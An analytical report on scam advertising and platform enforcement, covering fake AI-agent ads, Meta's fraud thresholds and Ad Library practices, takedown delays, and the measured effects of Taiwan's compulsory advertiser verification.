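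The share of ads that are fraudulent matters for any duty to check them. Suppose a check catches 90% of fraudulent ads and wrongly blocks 2% of honest ones. If 31% of ads are fraudulent, then out of every 1,000 ads the check blocks 279 fraudulent ads and 14 honest ones. If 3% are fraudulent, it blocks 27 fraudulent ads and 19 honest ones. If only one in 1,000 is fraudulent, it would block about 20 honest ads for each fraudulent one, and a platform would have good reason to object.

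### What victims report losing

Reported US losses to scams that began on social media rose from $261 million in 2020 to $1.9 billion in 2024 and $2.1 billion in 2025, according to the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026). More than 40% of the people who lost money to such scams said it started when they ordered something they had seen in an ad. Investment scams cost the most, at $1.1 billion, and often began with an ad or a post that offered to teach people to invest.

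These figures depend on victims reporting fraud. The FTC cites a study in which only 4.8% of people who had experienced mass-market fraud complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a private body that handles consumer complaints. The true total is probably lower than the $44 billion you get by dividing $2.1 billion by 4.8%, because people who lose large sums are probably more likely to complain than people who lose $30 on a pair of shoes. The 2025 total also leaves out the weeks of the government shutdown, when the agency collected no reports. The "social media" category includes fake friends and romance scams as well as ads.

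If the internal estimate is about right, scammers pay Meta $7 billion a year for ads. They would not keep doing so unless they took more than that from victims, so victims' worldwide losses through Meta's ads are probably above $7 billion a year. This reasoning fails for ads that criminals buy with stolen cards or hijacked accounts, because someone else pays for them.

Fake agents may hardly appear in the FTC's figures. Someone who found one through a Google search would not be counted as having met it on social media. Air AI's customers knew whom they had paid, but a person whose passwords an infostealer copied may lose money weeks later without knowing that the cause was a command they pasted while installing a coding tool.

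### What nobody has measured about AI tools

No published study measures what share of ads for AI tools are fake. The estimates above all cover social media or news sites, but the known fake agents reached people mainly through search ads, which appear when someone is already looking for a particular product. The fraud rate for a search such as "Claude Code install" could be far above a platform's average while a scam campaign is running and close to zero the rest of the time.

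No one knows how many people who see a fake ad go on to install the product. The nearest figure is the one compromised organisation per 245 page views in the Huntress case, which leaves out everyone who saw the ad but never reached the page. Software stores do display install counts. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) describes a browser extension that posed as the Chinese AI service DeepSeek and had about 350 installs, compared with 10,000 users for the fake Perplexity extension. But the DeepSeek extension was harmless until an update made it malicious, so its install count isn't the number of victims.

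Measuring the first quantity would require a random sample of the ads that Google and Microsoft show on searches for AI products, weighted by how often each ad appears. To get past cloaking, testers would have to follow each ad on both Macs and Windows PCs, from several countries. The sample would need to include ads that the platform had approved, since a sample of removed ads would repeat the flaw in the enforcement counts. If about 3% of the ads were fake, 1,000 impressions would put the estimate within roughly one percentage point of the true rate. If one in 1,000 were fake, getting within 50% of the true rate would take about 15,000 impressions.

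To measure the second quantity, the ad platform would need to disclose how many impressions and clicks each fake ad received before removal. Google has these numbers because it bills advertisers from them. Security companies could add how many computers later contacted the addresses the malware came from, and a regulator or outside auditor could combine the counts without publishing anyone's browsing history. Google and Microsoft could produce the impressions and clicks for campaigns already on record, such as the 33 Google ad campaigns that Trend Micro counted, without new research.

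## How well does removing bad ads work?

Removing a fraudulent ad protects only the people who have not yet seen it. The ad earns money until the platform finds it, and its buyer can then cheaply return with a new ad or account. In late 2025 a Reuters reporter tested Meta's rules with ads that promised a 10% weekly return. In the articles that the Pulitzer Prizes republished, he describes buying access to advertising accounts for $30 or less each, plus a commission on his spending. His ads began going live within 20 minutes, and more than 20,000 people saw them.

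A scam that makes $20 an hour after paying for its ads would earn back the price of a $30 account in an hour and a half. If Meta cut the life of each ad from three days to one, the scammer would need three times as many accounts, which is a small expense at that price. Faster removal therefore helps much more if the platform also makes it hard for scammers to return.

### How long bad ads stay up

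Platforms' own reports usually measure the wrong interval. According to *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025), these reports give the time between a notice and the platform's response. If an ad runs for four days before anyone reports it and the platform removes it a day later, the reported delay is one day, though the ad was visible for five. The audit instead counts from the date of posting, using an EU database in which platforms record their removals. The data cover all kinds of illegal content. They omit content that platforms never removed, so even this method probably understates how long illegal content stays up.

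The best evidence on ads is a KommAustria study of 634,000 fraudulent or problematic ads, collected from Meta's public Ad Library between September and November 2025. Meta had removed 62.4% of them by the time they were collected, usually by disabling the account behind them. Many had run for only a few hours or days, and in some types of fraud more than two-thirds ran for less than a day.

The researchers think scammers keep ad runs short to avoid review, though quick removal might explain some of the short runs. In Reuters' *Meta vowed to stop illegal financial ads in Britain* (2026), a Meta spokesperson says the company acts on the vast majority of reports within days. That is too slow to stop an ad that runs for only a few hours.

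Removal rates also varied greatly between types of fraud. The last column shows the average EU reach per ad for each type.

| Type of ad in KommAustria's study | Share Meta had removed | Accounts reached per ad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investment fraud | 78.2% | 1,520 |
| Job fraud | 78% | 950 |
| Dubious dietary supplements | 52% | 1,980 |
| Loan fraud | 11.8% | 290 |
| Subscription traps | 4.5% | 5,760 |

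KommAustria says subscription traps reached many people because the ads ran for a long time and Meta removed only a small share of them. Loan fraud doesn't fit that pattern, but the study found only 805 such ads. KommAustria also suspects that many subscription traps fall between misleading and clearly fraudulent advertising, which makes them harder to remove. Air AI's ads would probably have been just as hard to remove.

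Meta's experience with Chinese advertisers suggests that a sustained effort reduces fraud. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut the share of Chinese advertising revenue that came from banned content from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese ad agencies, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Meta says it always meant the team to be temporary. Since Meta made both changes at about the same time, it is unclear which contributed more to the rebound.

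Part of the delay came from Meta's own rules. When its software flagged an ad from one of its large Chinese agency partners, the ad stayed up until a person reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. Staff acknowledged in an internal document that the extra time was "adequate for scammers to accomplish their objectives". In May 2025 staff examined 800 Chinese accounts whose rule-breaking ads had brought in $28 million in a month, more than three-quarters of it through accounts protected by this rule. They proposed closing accounts responsible for only $2.8 million, and expected the advertisers to move to other accounts.

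### Coming back after a report or a ban

The fake Homebrew ads of February 2026 illustrate how little a single report can achieve. In *I Googled "brew upgrade" and Found a Malware Operation*, David describes searching Google for "brew upgrade packages" and clicking a sponsored link to a page on HackMD, a note-sharing site. The page contained an encoded command like those on the fake Claude Code pages. Google's records listed the buyer as a real advertising agency in Chile, and David suspected that criminals had hijacked its account.

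David reported the ad to Google and to HackMD. The next morning, the same search brought up an ad for a word-for-word copy of the page on another site, Craft. This time the buyer was an Argentine company that was also running ordinary ads for a supermarket chain.

David doesn't say whether Google had removed the first ad by then, so both may have been running at once. Either way, Google could have caught the second ad by comparing its page with the one David had reported. Meta seems to miss similar chances. Corrons and colleagues saw Meta remove scam ads while identical copies kept running, sometimes in the same advertiser's account. In several cases, scam ads they had reported themselves were still active afterwards.

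Comparing text would catch copies with few changes, but scammers can reword a page quickly. Corrons and colleagues found many ads that used look-alike or invisible characters, which leave the text readable to people but can defeat keyword filters.

Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), has come closest to measuring how often known offenders reappear. In one week of November 2025 it found 1,052 ads for currency trading and certain complex financial products on Meta's platforms, all from advertisers it had not authorised. According to Reuters, 56% came from advertisers that the FCA had already flagged to Meta. When the FCA repeated the check in December, a small number of repeat offenders again accounted for most of the illegal ads.

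In April 2026 the FCA asked social media platforms to take down 120 accounts where it had found 1,267 illegal ads by "finfluencers", people who promote financial products on social media. According to *FCA steps up global crackdown on finfluencers*, by the law firm Spencer West, 66% of the ads came from firms or individuals already on the FCA's public Warning List.

These are shares of ads, so they don't measure what proportion of banned advertisers return. They also combine ads from advertisers who came back after a ban with ads from advertisers the platforms may never have banned. But a platform could easily check new advertisers against the Warning List, and this would catch any listed advertiser still using the same name.

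Sometimes a ban doesn't close the account. KommAustria found new ads running under the same page ID after Meta's Ad Library had described the page as disabled. Meta also bans ads for nudifiers, which are apps that use AI to make fake nude pictures of real people. In September 2026, Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* reported that many of these ads came from repeat offenders who were easy to detect.

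Meta's rules also allowed many offences before a ban. According to a 2024 document, Meta blocked small advertisers only after flagging them at least eight times for promoting financial fraud. Some big spenders received more than 500 strikes and kept their accounts.

### What happens to users' reports

According to Meta's documents, safety staff estimated in 2023 that Facebook and Instagram users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports. The estimate does not cover reports about ads or reports that staff considered invalid. If it was right, Meta handled only about 4,000 valid reports a week correctly. Staff hoped to reduce the share it dismissed to 75%.

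Reports about ads have worked better, but still poorly. Between December 2025 and March 2026, BEUC, the umbrella organisation for European consumer groups, and its partners in 13 countries reported 893 suspected financial scam ads to Meta, TikTok and Google. According to BEUC's *Consumer groups file complaints against Meta, TikTok and Google*, the platforms took down 27% of the ads in response and rejected or ignored the reports about another 52%.

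According to BEUC's *Sponsored by Scammers*, Google removed 60% of the ads reported to it and TikTok removed 21%, while Meta rejected nearly 43% of the reports it received. TikTok said that another 37% of the ads had gone before it could review them, which is consistent with KommAustria's finding that such ads are short-lived. The three platforms can't be ranked properly because BEUC gives a rejection rate for Meta and removal rates for the others. Google's figure is the most relevant to fake agents, and it means that about four in ten reports from experienced consumer groups did not lead Google to remove the ad.

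In reply, Meta said it removed 159 million scam ads in 2025 and found 92% of them before anyone reported them, according to Dawn's *Google, Meta, TikTok hit by EU consumer complaints*. This implies that it removed nearly 13 million after a report. These figures don't include the reported ads that Meta left up, which is what BEUC tested.

Some reports of scam ads fail because the ads don't break the platform's rules. In late 2024 Singapore's police gave Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people there, and Meta's staff concluded that only 23% violated its policies. The rest broke the spirit of the policy "but not the letter". They included offers of 80% off a designer brand, fake concert tickets and job ads from people posing as big technology companies. Faster review wouldn't have caught these, because reviewers would have applied the same rules.

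Other people may never manage to file a report. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025), the European Commission preliminarily faulted Meta's tools for reporting illegal content in general. More than a year later, it also faulted Meta's tools for reporting scam ads.

Meta's main evidence of progress is that user reports of scam ads fell by 58% worldwide over 18 months, a figure it gave Reuters in November 2025. Fewer reports don't always mean fewer scams, but awkward reporting tools would explain the fall only if they had become worse, so part of it probably reflects fewer scams.

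Meta didn't always ban an advertiser, even after many complaints. In 2025 a Meta employee began circulating a weekly report on the "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser with the most user complaints about scams. Reuters checked five accounts from one of these reports and found two still live more than six months later. Meta took them down after Reuters asked about them.

### How sure Meta must be before it bans

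According to the documents, Meta bans an advertiser only when its automated systems are at least 95% certain that the advertiser is committing fraud. Meta lets likely scammers below that threshold keep advertising but charges them more.

A simple calculation brings out what the 95% rule implies. Let p be the probability that an advertiser is a fraud, C the cost of banning an honest advertiser, and D the cost of missing a scammer. A ban is a mistake only if the advertiser is honest, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Leaving the advertiser alone has an expected cost of p × D. Banning is the cheaper choice when p × D is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

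p > C / (C + D)

This threshold equals 0.95 only if C is 19 times D, so Meta's rule treats one wrongful ban as being as bad as 19 missed scammers. If 100 advertisers each have a 90% chance of being frauds, the rule lets all 100 keep advertising, though about 90 of them are scammers. If the two mistakes were equally bad, Meta should ban advertisers at a 50% chance of fraud. If missing a scammer were nine times as bad as a wrongful ban, it should ban them at 10%.

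A ratio of 19 to one is hard to defend if D includes victims' losses. An honest business that Meta bans by mistake loses sales until it wins an appeal, while a scammer who stays can defraud many people. But victims bear most of the losses from fraud, and Meta earns money from the ads, so D may look small to Meta.

The model depends on the software's estimates being accurate. If only 80% of the advertisers it scores at 95% are frauds, the implied ratio is four to one. Meta may also have picked 95% because it is a conventional round number, without doing this calculation. D varies from case to case, since a fake agent can do far more damage than a fake shop, so a single threshold can't suit both.

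The model also assumes that the alternative to a ban is doing nothing, but Meta charges suspected scammers more for ads. Suppose the higher price prevents half the harm a scammer would do and costs an honest advertiser a tenth as much as a ban. A 95% threshold for choosing a ban over the higher price would then imply that banning an honest advertiser does about 11 times as much harm as leaving a scammer alone.

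However, if scammers can easily replace banned accounts, a platform needs to be more certain of fraud before a ban is worthwhile. Banning a scammer who returns the next morning prevents only a day's harm, while an honest firm banned by mistake may lose weeks of trade. A platform that can keep banned advertisers out therefore has reason to ban on weaker evidence.

A February 2025 document says that the Meta team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million in the first half of that year. That total included revenue lost from honest ads blocked by mistake as well as from scams. If this was a hard limit, the team could give up only about 4% of what Meta estimated it was earning from high-risk scam ads. Meta says that the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

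### Charging suspects more

Before its ad auction, Meta estimates how likely each advertiser is to be a fraud, and likely scammers have to pay more to win. This should reduce the number of scam ads people see, because some scams stop being profitable at the higher price. The scams that remain will tend to be those that take the most from each victim.

Uren (2025), in *Reuters Blows Lid on Meta's Fraud Profit Scandal*, objects that charging suspected scammers more could equally encourage Meta to accept risky ads, because "a scammer's penalty is Meta's profit". Meta replies that its tests showed a decline in scam reports and a slight decline in total ad revenue. If so, Meta didn't gain overall from charging suspects more than the normal price. But Uren's objection still applies when the alternative is a ban, since a banned advertiser pays nothing.

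Meta found that more than half the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its top 200 advertisers, broke its rules against deceptive practices. It responded by keeping the company as a customer and charging it more. Meta says it later cut ties with the company.

Higher prices would do little against fake agents whose ads run from hijacked accounts, because the account's owner pays the bill and their honest record might keep the estimated probability of fraud low. The documents describe only Meta's rules, and Google may use a different threshold.

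### Searching the Ad Library before the regulators did

In 2024 Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify all its advertisers' identities. It noticed that Japanese regulators were searching its Ad Library as a simple test of how well it was tackling scams. Reuters reports that Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users searched for most in the library, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted fraudulent-looking ads from both the library and Meta's platforms. The documents describe the aim as making problem content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists".

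By the end of the effort, staff were finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none in the last four days. A prominent legislator said that fraudulent ads were already decreasing, and Japan did not introduce the verification rule.

Meta's spokesman said this is not misleading, because the company removes the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. He added that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platform. The deletions did protect people from those ads. But suppose 10,000 scam ads are running and 500 of them contain the words that regulators search for. If Meta deletes those 500, regulators' searches will find nothing while 95% of the scam ads keep running.

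Meta later used the tactic in other markets, including the United States, Europe, India and Brazil, and built lists of keywords for each country to "mimic what regulators may search for". It also changed the library so that its systems recheck ads whenever they appear in a new search. This can remove real scams, but a researcher who repeats a search a week later may find fewer scams partly because of the first search.

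Other gaps in the library may have innocent causes. KommAustria recorded almost 2,300 ads for fake family shops under the name "Ella Weber", but a later search for the name found nothing. Some ads appeared under the advertiser's name but not in a search for words in their text, so KommAustria had to drop several celebrities from its search terms. It couldn't tell whether this was a technical fault or a deliberate restriction. Social Media Lab's *The Hidden Game* points out that Meta often deletes the whole Facebook page behind a scam campaign along with its ads, which leaves outsiders with no record.

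Scam ads found in the library are still good evidence that those ads ran, so KommAustria's count works as a minimum. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that scams are rare, and a falling count is weak evidence of progress. Broad collections, such as the one Corrons and colleagues gathered, are harder to clean up in advance than searches for a few celebrity names. A regulator could avoid the problem by requiring a random sample of all the ads Meta has billed for, including those it later removed, since Meta couldn't predict which ads it would include.

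Reuters notes that Google's ad library, unlike Meta's, does not make it easy to find scam ads by keyword. Someone looking for fake Claude Code ads there would probably need to know the advertiser's name, which could be an unrelated one, such as that of a nutrition company.

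## Does checking who advertisers are reduce fraud?

Verifying advertisers reduces fraud, but probably by less than a third on its own. In Meta's internal tests, scam ads fell by up to 29% where governments made verification compulsory. Taiwan's government reports drops of more than 90%, but it introduced several other measures at about the same time. Verification is even less effective against fake AI agents, because the criminals behind them often advertise through accounts that have already been verified.

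### What platforms ask for

Platforms use the word "verified" for very different checks. For *Advertiser Verification Across Platforms* (2026), staff at Check My Ads Institute, an advertising watchdog, went through the verification process on several platforms. All of them asked for a business address or location, but only TikTok, Google and Microsoft asked for proof of identity.

TikTok accepted one document, such as a certificate of incorporation. Microsoft asked for tax and registration numbers and let advertisers add documents such as partnership letters and proof that they owned their web domain. If Microsoft had required proof of domain ownership for each ad's destination, it could have stopped the fake Claude Desktop ads that ran on Bing the following month.

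Google asked the most questions. It wanted to know who creates the ads and the website, who pays, whether anyone else signs in to the account, and whether the advertiser needs permission to use the brands it displays. These questions can help detect agencies, shared accounts and impersonation, but a criminal can give false answers. Google warned that the payer's name would appear in its public ad records but "won't be verified". It also asked Check My Ads to verify again, without giving a reason, but this was more than six months after its first campaign, when most scam campaigns would be over.

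X asked for much less. Check My Ads needed a web address, a payment method and an email address that wasn't from a free provider. X then held the campaign until the account was "verified", which meant buying a $10-a-month subscription. Verification came within a second of payment. Paying shows only that the buyer has a working payment method, which could be a stolen card.

Thrad, which sells ads inside AI chatbots, did not ask for proof of identity before setup but still labelled Check My Ads's account "verified". A chatbot would be a natural place to advertise a fake agent, since people ask chatbots how to install software. However, Thrad delayed the campaign for several weeks and then rejected it, saying Check My Ads did not fit its "ideal customer profile". The test therefore can't show whether Thrad would have run a scammer's ad.

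Check My Ads is an honest advertiser and submitted no forged documents, so its audit covers what platforms ask for but not how well they check the answers.

Meta verifies only some advertisers, depending on factors such as where their ads run and whether they have broken its rules. In March, Meta (2026) promised that verified advertisers would bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%. It said the rest would come from low-risk businesses "like your local ice cream shop", but that remainder could still include a lot of fraud. Meta took in more than $200 billion in 2025, according to AsiaOne's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), and nearly all its revenue comes from ads. The unverified tenth would therefore be worth about $20 billion a year, almost three times what Meta estimated it was earning from high-risk scam ads. The effect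 on fraud will depend on how well Meta can tell which businesses are low-risk.

### How Taiwan made verification compulsory

Taiwan is the best test of compulsory verification, because both the government and Meta measured what happened. In 2023, after a sharp rise in ads for investment scams, Taiwan ordered social media platforms to verify anyone advertising financial products. Reuters reports that regulators also told Meta to respond to fraud reports within 24 hours. Meta got the extra time it asked for but did not fix the problem to the regulators' satisfaction.

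Police takedown orders weren't enough either. Taipei Times (2024) quotes police officer Samuel Lin as writing that police had ordered platforms to take down 140,000 fake ads between January 2023 and July 2024. In *公布113年第二季網路廣告平臺業者刊登違法投資廣告* (2024), published on their anti-fraud site, 165全民防騙網, the police complained that ads similar to those they had reported kept appearing.

Taiwan then extended the duty to all advertisers through the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act of 2024. The platforms it covers include Google, Meta, TikTok and the messaging service LINE, according to *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, a guide by the law firm Winkler Partners. Since 1 January 2025, these companies have had to verify both the advertiser and whoever pays for the ad. They must also remove a suspected scam ad within 24 hours of an official notice. A company that fails in these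 duties may share liability for victims' losses.

According to the guide, fines normally range from NT$200,000 to NT$10 million, or about $6,900 to $345,000. Meta's staff wrote that regulators had threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. The staff calculated that the total would exceed Meta's profit in Taiwan, so leaving the country would cost less than disobeying.

That calculation is plausible. Meta estimated that ads breaking its rules on false advertising and banned products made up about 18% of its advertising in Taiwan and brought in $342 million a year. Fines of $180,000 each for 1,900 ads would equal that revenue, and the government's scans found more than 77,000 high-risk investment ads in the worst week of 2024. Meta rushed to verify its advertisers before the deadline.

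The fines Taiwan has collected are small by comparison. It fined Meta about $590,000 in 2025 for four violations. In August 2026 it fined Meta another NT$10 million in a single day, half for breaking the rules on disclosing AI-generated likenesses and half for failing to deal properly with scam ads, according to 三立新聞網's *涉違詐防條例挨罰千萬*. The threat of a separate fine for each ad seems to have had more effect than the fines themselves.

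### Why the reported falls differ so much

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs told Reuters that a year of stricter rules had cut investment scam ads by 96% and impersonation ads by 94%. In Meta's tests, scam ads fell immediately by up to 29% in the markets that required verification, including Taiwan and Singapore. Both results could be right, because they measure different things over different periods.

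*United Against Fraud* (2026), from the Ministry of Digital Affairs, reports that high-risk investment ads fell from 77,484 in the worst week of 2024 to an average of about 388 a week by June 2026, and impersonation ads fell from 38,139 to about 670. The figures come from the ministry's own scans of advertising platforms, which began in December 2023.

Starting from the worst week exaggerates the fall in investment scam ads. Suppose an ordinary week in 2024 had a quarter as many of these ads as the worst one. If the 96% figure also starts from the worst week, the fall from an ordinary week would be 84%. By June 2026, the fall from an ordinary week would be 98%, so the choice of starting week can't explain most of the decline.

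The other problem is that a scan finds only the ads it can recognise, so scammers who change their wording or their type of scam could drop out of the count while their ads keep running. The ministry also runs a website where people report fraud, and it has notified platforms of more than 20,000 confirmed cases a month on average since September 2024. The June scans would come to only about 4,500 a month. The figures aren't directly comparable because the reports include messages as well as ads and cover a longer period, but the scans clearly miss a lot. Meta has also deleted ads that regulators are likely to search for, which could lower the count, although Reuters does not say that Meta did this in Taiwan.

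Other counts gave quite different results. According to 陳 (2025), Taiwan's financial regulator counted 23,330 reports of scam ads on Meta and Google in the first five months of 2025, 7.1% more than in the same months of 2024, even though verification had become compulsory in January. Reports can rise because people get better at recognising scams, which is how officials explain a rise in public complaints about financial fraud.

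The most useful figures are counts of victims. Investment fraud in Taiwan fell from 186 cases a day in December 2024 to 90 by March 2025, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan sees 48% drop in investment fraud cases* (2025). That is a 52% drop, and the 48% in the title is the share that remained. Other fraud fell by 20% over the same period.

The difference between the two gives a rough idea of how much the measures against investment fraud achieved. If investment fraud had also fallen by 20%, there would have been about 149 cases a day. The actual figure was 40% lower, which is much closer to Meta's 29% than to the ministry's 96%. Verification probably accounts for only part of the 40%, because rapid removal and the government's scans also targeted investment ads. But if verification also reduced other kinds of fraud, this comparison would understate its effect.

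Phone and text scam attempts, which ad checks don't cover, also fell in Taiwan, by 36.97% year on year, according to figures from the company behind Whoscall, a caller-identification app (Focus Taiwan, *Phone, text scam attempts fall 36.97% year-on-year in Taiwan*, 2026).

| Measure | Who counted | Period | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investment scam ads | Ministry of Digital Affairs | About a year to late 2025 | −96% |
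| Investment scam ads | Ministry of Digital Affairs | Worst week of 2024 to June 2026 | −99% |
| Impersonation ads | Ministry of Digital Affairs | About a year to late 2025 | −94% |
| Impersonation ads | Ministry of Digital Affairs | Worst week of 2024 to June 2026 | −98% |
| Scam ads where verification is compulsory | Meta | Immediately after the change | Up to −29% |
| Reports of scam ads on Meta and Google | Financial regulator | January–May 2025, against a year earlier | +7.1% |
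| Investment fraud cases | Anti-fraud Command Center | December 2024 to March 2025 | −52% |
| Other fraud cases | Anti-fraud Command Center | December 2024 to March 2025 | −20% |
| Scam calls and texts | Maker of Whoscall | 2025, against 2024 | −37% |

Another of Meta's findings suggests that verification alone could not have produced a fall of 96%. Unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problematic advertising as those who had submitted their details. If this refers to the total amount, permanently blocking all ads from unverified advertisers would have removed only 67% of the problem ads.

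Reuters' wording could also mean that an unverified advertiser's ads were twice as likely to be bad. Let v be the share of ads that come from verified advertisers, and r the share of those ads that are bad. Before verification becomes compulsory, the overall share of bad ads is:

v × r + (1 − v) × 2r = (2 − v) × r

If every advertiser then behaves like the verified ones, the share drops to r, a proportional fall of (1 − v) / (2 − v). Verified sources brought in 55% of Meta's worldwide ad revenue in 2024. With v at 0.55, the fall is 31%, close to the 29% that Meta measured. The match could be a coincidence, because Taiwan's verified share may have been different and Meta's "problematic" ads include banned goods as well as scams. But it suggests that 29% is a reasonable estimate of the effect of verification alone.

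Most of the remaining fall in the ministry's count probably came from other measures. In 2024 the Ministry of Digital Affairs announced that it would use AI tools, including one that extracts keywords typical of fraud, to find scam ads on social media. Mashdigi's *Meta removed 780 million fraudulent ads in Taiwan* (the correct figure is 7.8 million) reports that Meta also introduced facial recognition there to catch ads that misuse celebrities' pictures. Facial recognition seems more likely than identity checks on ad buyers to have caused the fall in ads that impersonate famous people.

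Scammers have also adapted. Meta says they are moving from ads to private messages. KOCPC's *Meta announced its anti-fraud results in Taiwan* (2026) reports that "one-page" shopping scams, which use a single web page as a fake shop, rose by 733%. These scams could grow without affecting either of the ministry's two categories.

Meta's removals of scam ads in Taiwan also rose, from about 360,000 a month between March 2024 and December 2025 (7.8 million in total) to more than 500,000 a month in the first half of 2026 (3.1 million in total). Better detection could explain the increase, but many scammers were still submitting ads more than a year after verification became compulsory.

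### What verification costs, and where blocked ads go

According to Meta's documents, when Taiwan's rule blocked an ad, Meta's system showed it more often in other countries. Many advertisers choose several countries at once, so the system can spend the same budget in the countries that remain. Meta recovered much of the lost revenue this way, and its staff noted that the harm moved to those countries too. Unlike most displacement, this requires no action from the scammer.

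The 29% fall is for Taiwan alone, and the worldwide fall could be close to zero. Suppose a scammer's budget would buy 1,000 views in Taiwan and 4,000 elsewhere. If views cost the same everywhere and the ad is blocked in Taiwan, the same budget would buy about 5,000 views elsewhere. Taiwan's users would be safer, but the scam would get about as many views as before.

A platform could keep scam ads from moving between countries by stopping an ad everywhere when its buyer fails a check in any country. Honest advertisers would have to finish verifying before their ads could run again, but scammers could no longer avoid the check by running the ad in other countries. Fewer scams would also move if more large markets required verification, as the SCAM Act, a bill in the US Congress, proposes. Meta's staff concluded that verification had to be "enforced globally" to avoid just moving scams around.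 According to briefing notes for Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, regulators in the countries receiving the displaced fraud would probably crack down.

Meta estimated that verifying all advertisers would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%. That would be about $7.9 billion of its 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. Meta could introduce the checks in any country in less than six weeks.

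Much of the lost revenue would be money Meta should not be earning. If verification removed 29% of the $16 billion that Meta projected from scams and banned goods in 2024, Meta would lose about $4.6 billion. The other $3.3 billion would be lost from honest advertisers who failed the check or didn't bother with it, and some of them would return after completing the paperwork. This split is rough because both the 29% and the 4.8% are upper limits.

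A company that verifies advertisers for Google quoted Meta at least $20 per advertiser. At that price, the $2 billion would pay for 100 million checks, so either the real price was well above the minimum or most of the cost was for something else, such as staff and software. Meta says it rejected the company because the company's process took too long.

Meta planned to announce verification of all advertisers in the first half of 2025, but postponed and later cancelled the announcement. In its internal "playbook", Meta advises staff to offer regulators a voluntary scheme first, ask for time to let it work, and then verify only "new and risky" advertisers. Its March 2026 target is for verified advertisers to account for 90% of revenue, which is broader but would still leave some advertisers unverified.

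On 3 December 2026 the European Commission listed advertiser verification among the steps Meta could take against scam ads. Meta rejected the Commission's preliminary findings and said it already uses verification, among other measures. It had earlier told Reuters that verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside other tools that have more impact. Taiwan's results support combining verification with other tools, but not leaving it out.

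### How fake agents pass identity checks

Google has gone further than Meta. It said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of its advertisers, but it still sold most of the known ads for fake AI agents. Unverified advertisers can't explain this, because researchers found verified buyers behind several of the campaigns. Google's figure is a share of advertisers and Meta's is a share of revenue, so the two figures don't show how much more Google checks.

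A hijacked account passes verification because its real owner passed. Compulsory verification could even encourage hijacking, since it makes approved accounts more valuable to criminals who can't get approval honestly. Google often requires advertisers to verify again after changing their billing details, but this won't catch a thief who leaves the owner's card on the account.

Taiwan's rules may offer a better defence. Platforms there can choose verification methods to match the risk, including one-time passwords and FIDO, a sign-in standard that ties an account to a particular device or security key. One-time passwords offer limited protection, because a fake login page can collect those too. FIDO is much harder to fool, but platforms would have to require it when someone creates an ad as well as at sign-in, because malware called infostealers copies the browser cookies that keep people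 signed in, which can let a thief skip the login page.

A front company passes advertiser identity checks because it legally exists, as CoinSun did when it advertised the fake ChatGPT Atlas browser. Check My Ads wants platforms to verify a company's physical location and its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. That would make front companies more expensive to use, though a criminal could pay someone to pose as the owner.

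An agency passes verification on behalf of clients the platform may know nothing about. Taiwan's requirement to verify the payer as well as the advertiser helps if the client pays for the ads directly. If the agency pays and bills the client later, both checks can identify only the agency. The platform would then have to require agencies to identify each client and hold the agencies responsible for false answers.

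Identity checks are more useful after a platform has caught a scammer. On Meta, an unverified advertiser needs only a user account, which anyone can open with an email address or phone number, so a banned scammer can sign up again. If the ban applies to a verified person or company, the scammer needs a new identity to return.

If this raised the price of a usable account from $30 to $300, a scam that makes $20 an hour after paying for its ads would need 15 hours to recover the cost instead of an hour and a half. If the platform also usually removed scam ads within 12 hours, the scam would usually lose money, but it could still profit if accounts cost $30 or if its ads stayed up for more than 15 hours.

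In September 2026, 20 months after verification became compulsory, the Ministry of Digital Affairs reported that scammers were still avoiding detection by rotating accounts and impersonating other people. It urged platforms to extend their blacklists to related accounts so that banned advertisers could not return. Platforms could link accounts through shared payment cards, devices or landing pages, which would catch some scammers who use a different name each time.

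### Checking permission to sell

Google checks financial advertisers more strictly, including whether they have permission to sell what they advertise. Search Engine Roundtable (2026) reports that Google extended this check to 24 more European countries on 23 July 2026. The advertiser first applies to G2, an outside compliance company, and tells it what services the advertiser provides, whether it has a licence and what its registration number is. The advertiser must prove that the financial regulator authorises it or that it is exempt. G2 then issues a code that the advertiser uses to apply to Google.

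Google says this system has helped it block or remove 327.8 million unauthorised financial ads worldwide. The figure doesn't measure how many such ads got through.

Taiwan offers a better comparison. Since 2022, according to 劉 (2024), Google has allowed only organisations authorised by Taiwan's regulators to advertise financial services there. In the second quarter of 2024, before the general verification duty began, Taiwan's police asked Meta to remove 46,517 investment scam ads and Google to remove 1,466, a ratio of about 32 to one. From April 2023 to May 2025, the financial regulator counted 81,471 reports for Meta and 12,772 for Google, a ratio of about six to one.

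The licence check probably explains part of the gap. Other possible reasons are that Meta's library makes scam ads easier to find and that scammers may prefer a social media feed for fake celebrity endorsements. The difference between the two ratios is also a reason not to rely on either number.

Thousands of scam ads still appeared on Google. One reason may be that a licence check applies only to ads that the platform recognises as financial. Taiwan's police warn about wording such as offers of free books and invitations to join an "official" LINE account. An ad for a free book may not mention investing, and the scammer may raise it only after the victim has joined the chat group.

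Scammers promoting fake agents would find this check harder to avoid, because an ad for a fake Claude Code has to look like an ad for the real one to get clicks. Since no regulator licenses AI agents, Anthropic and OpenAI would have to tell Google which advertisers they authorise, perhaps by issuing codes as G2 does.

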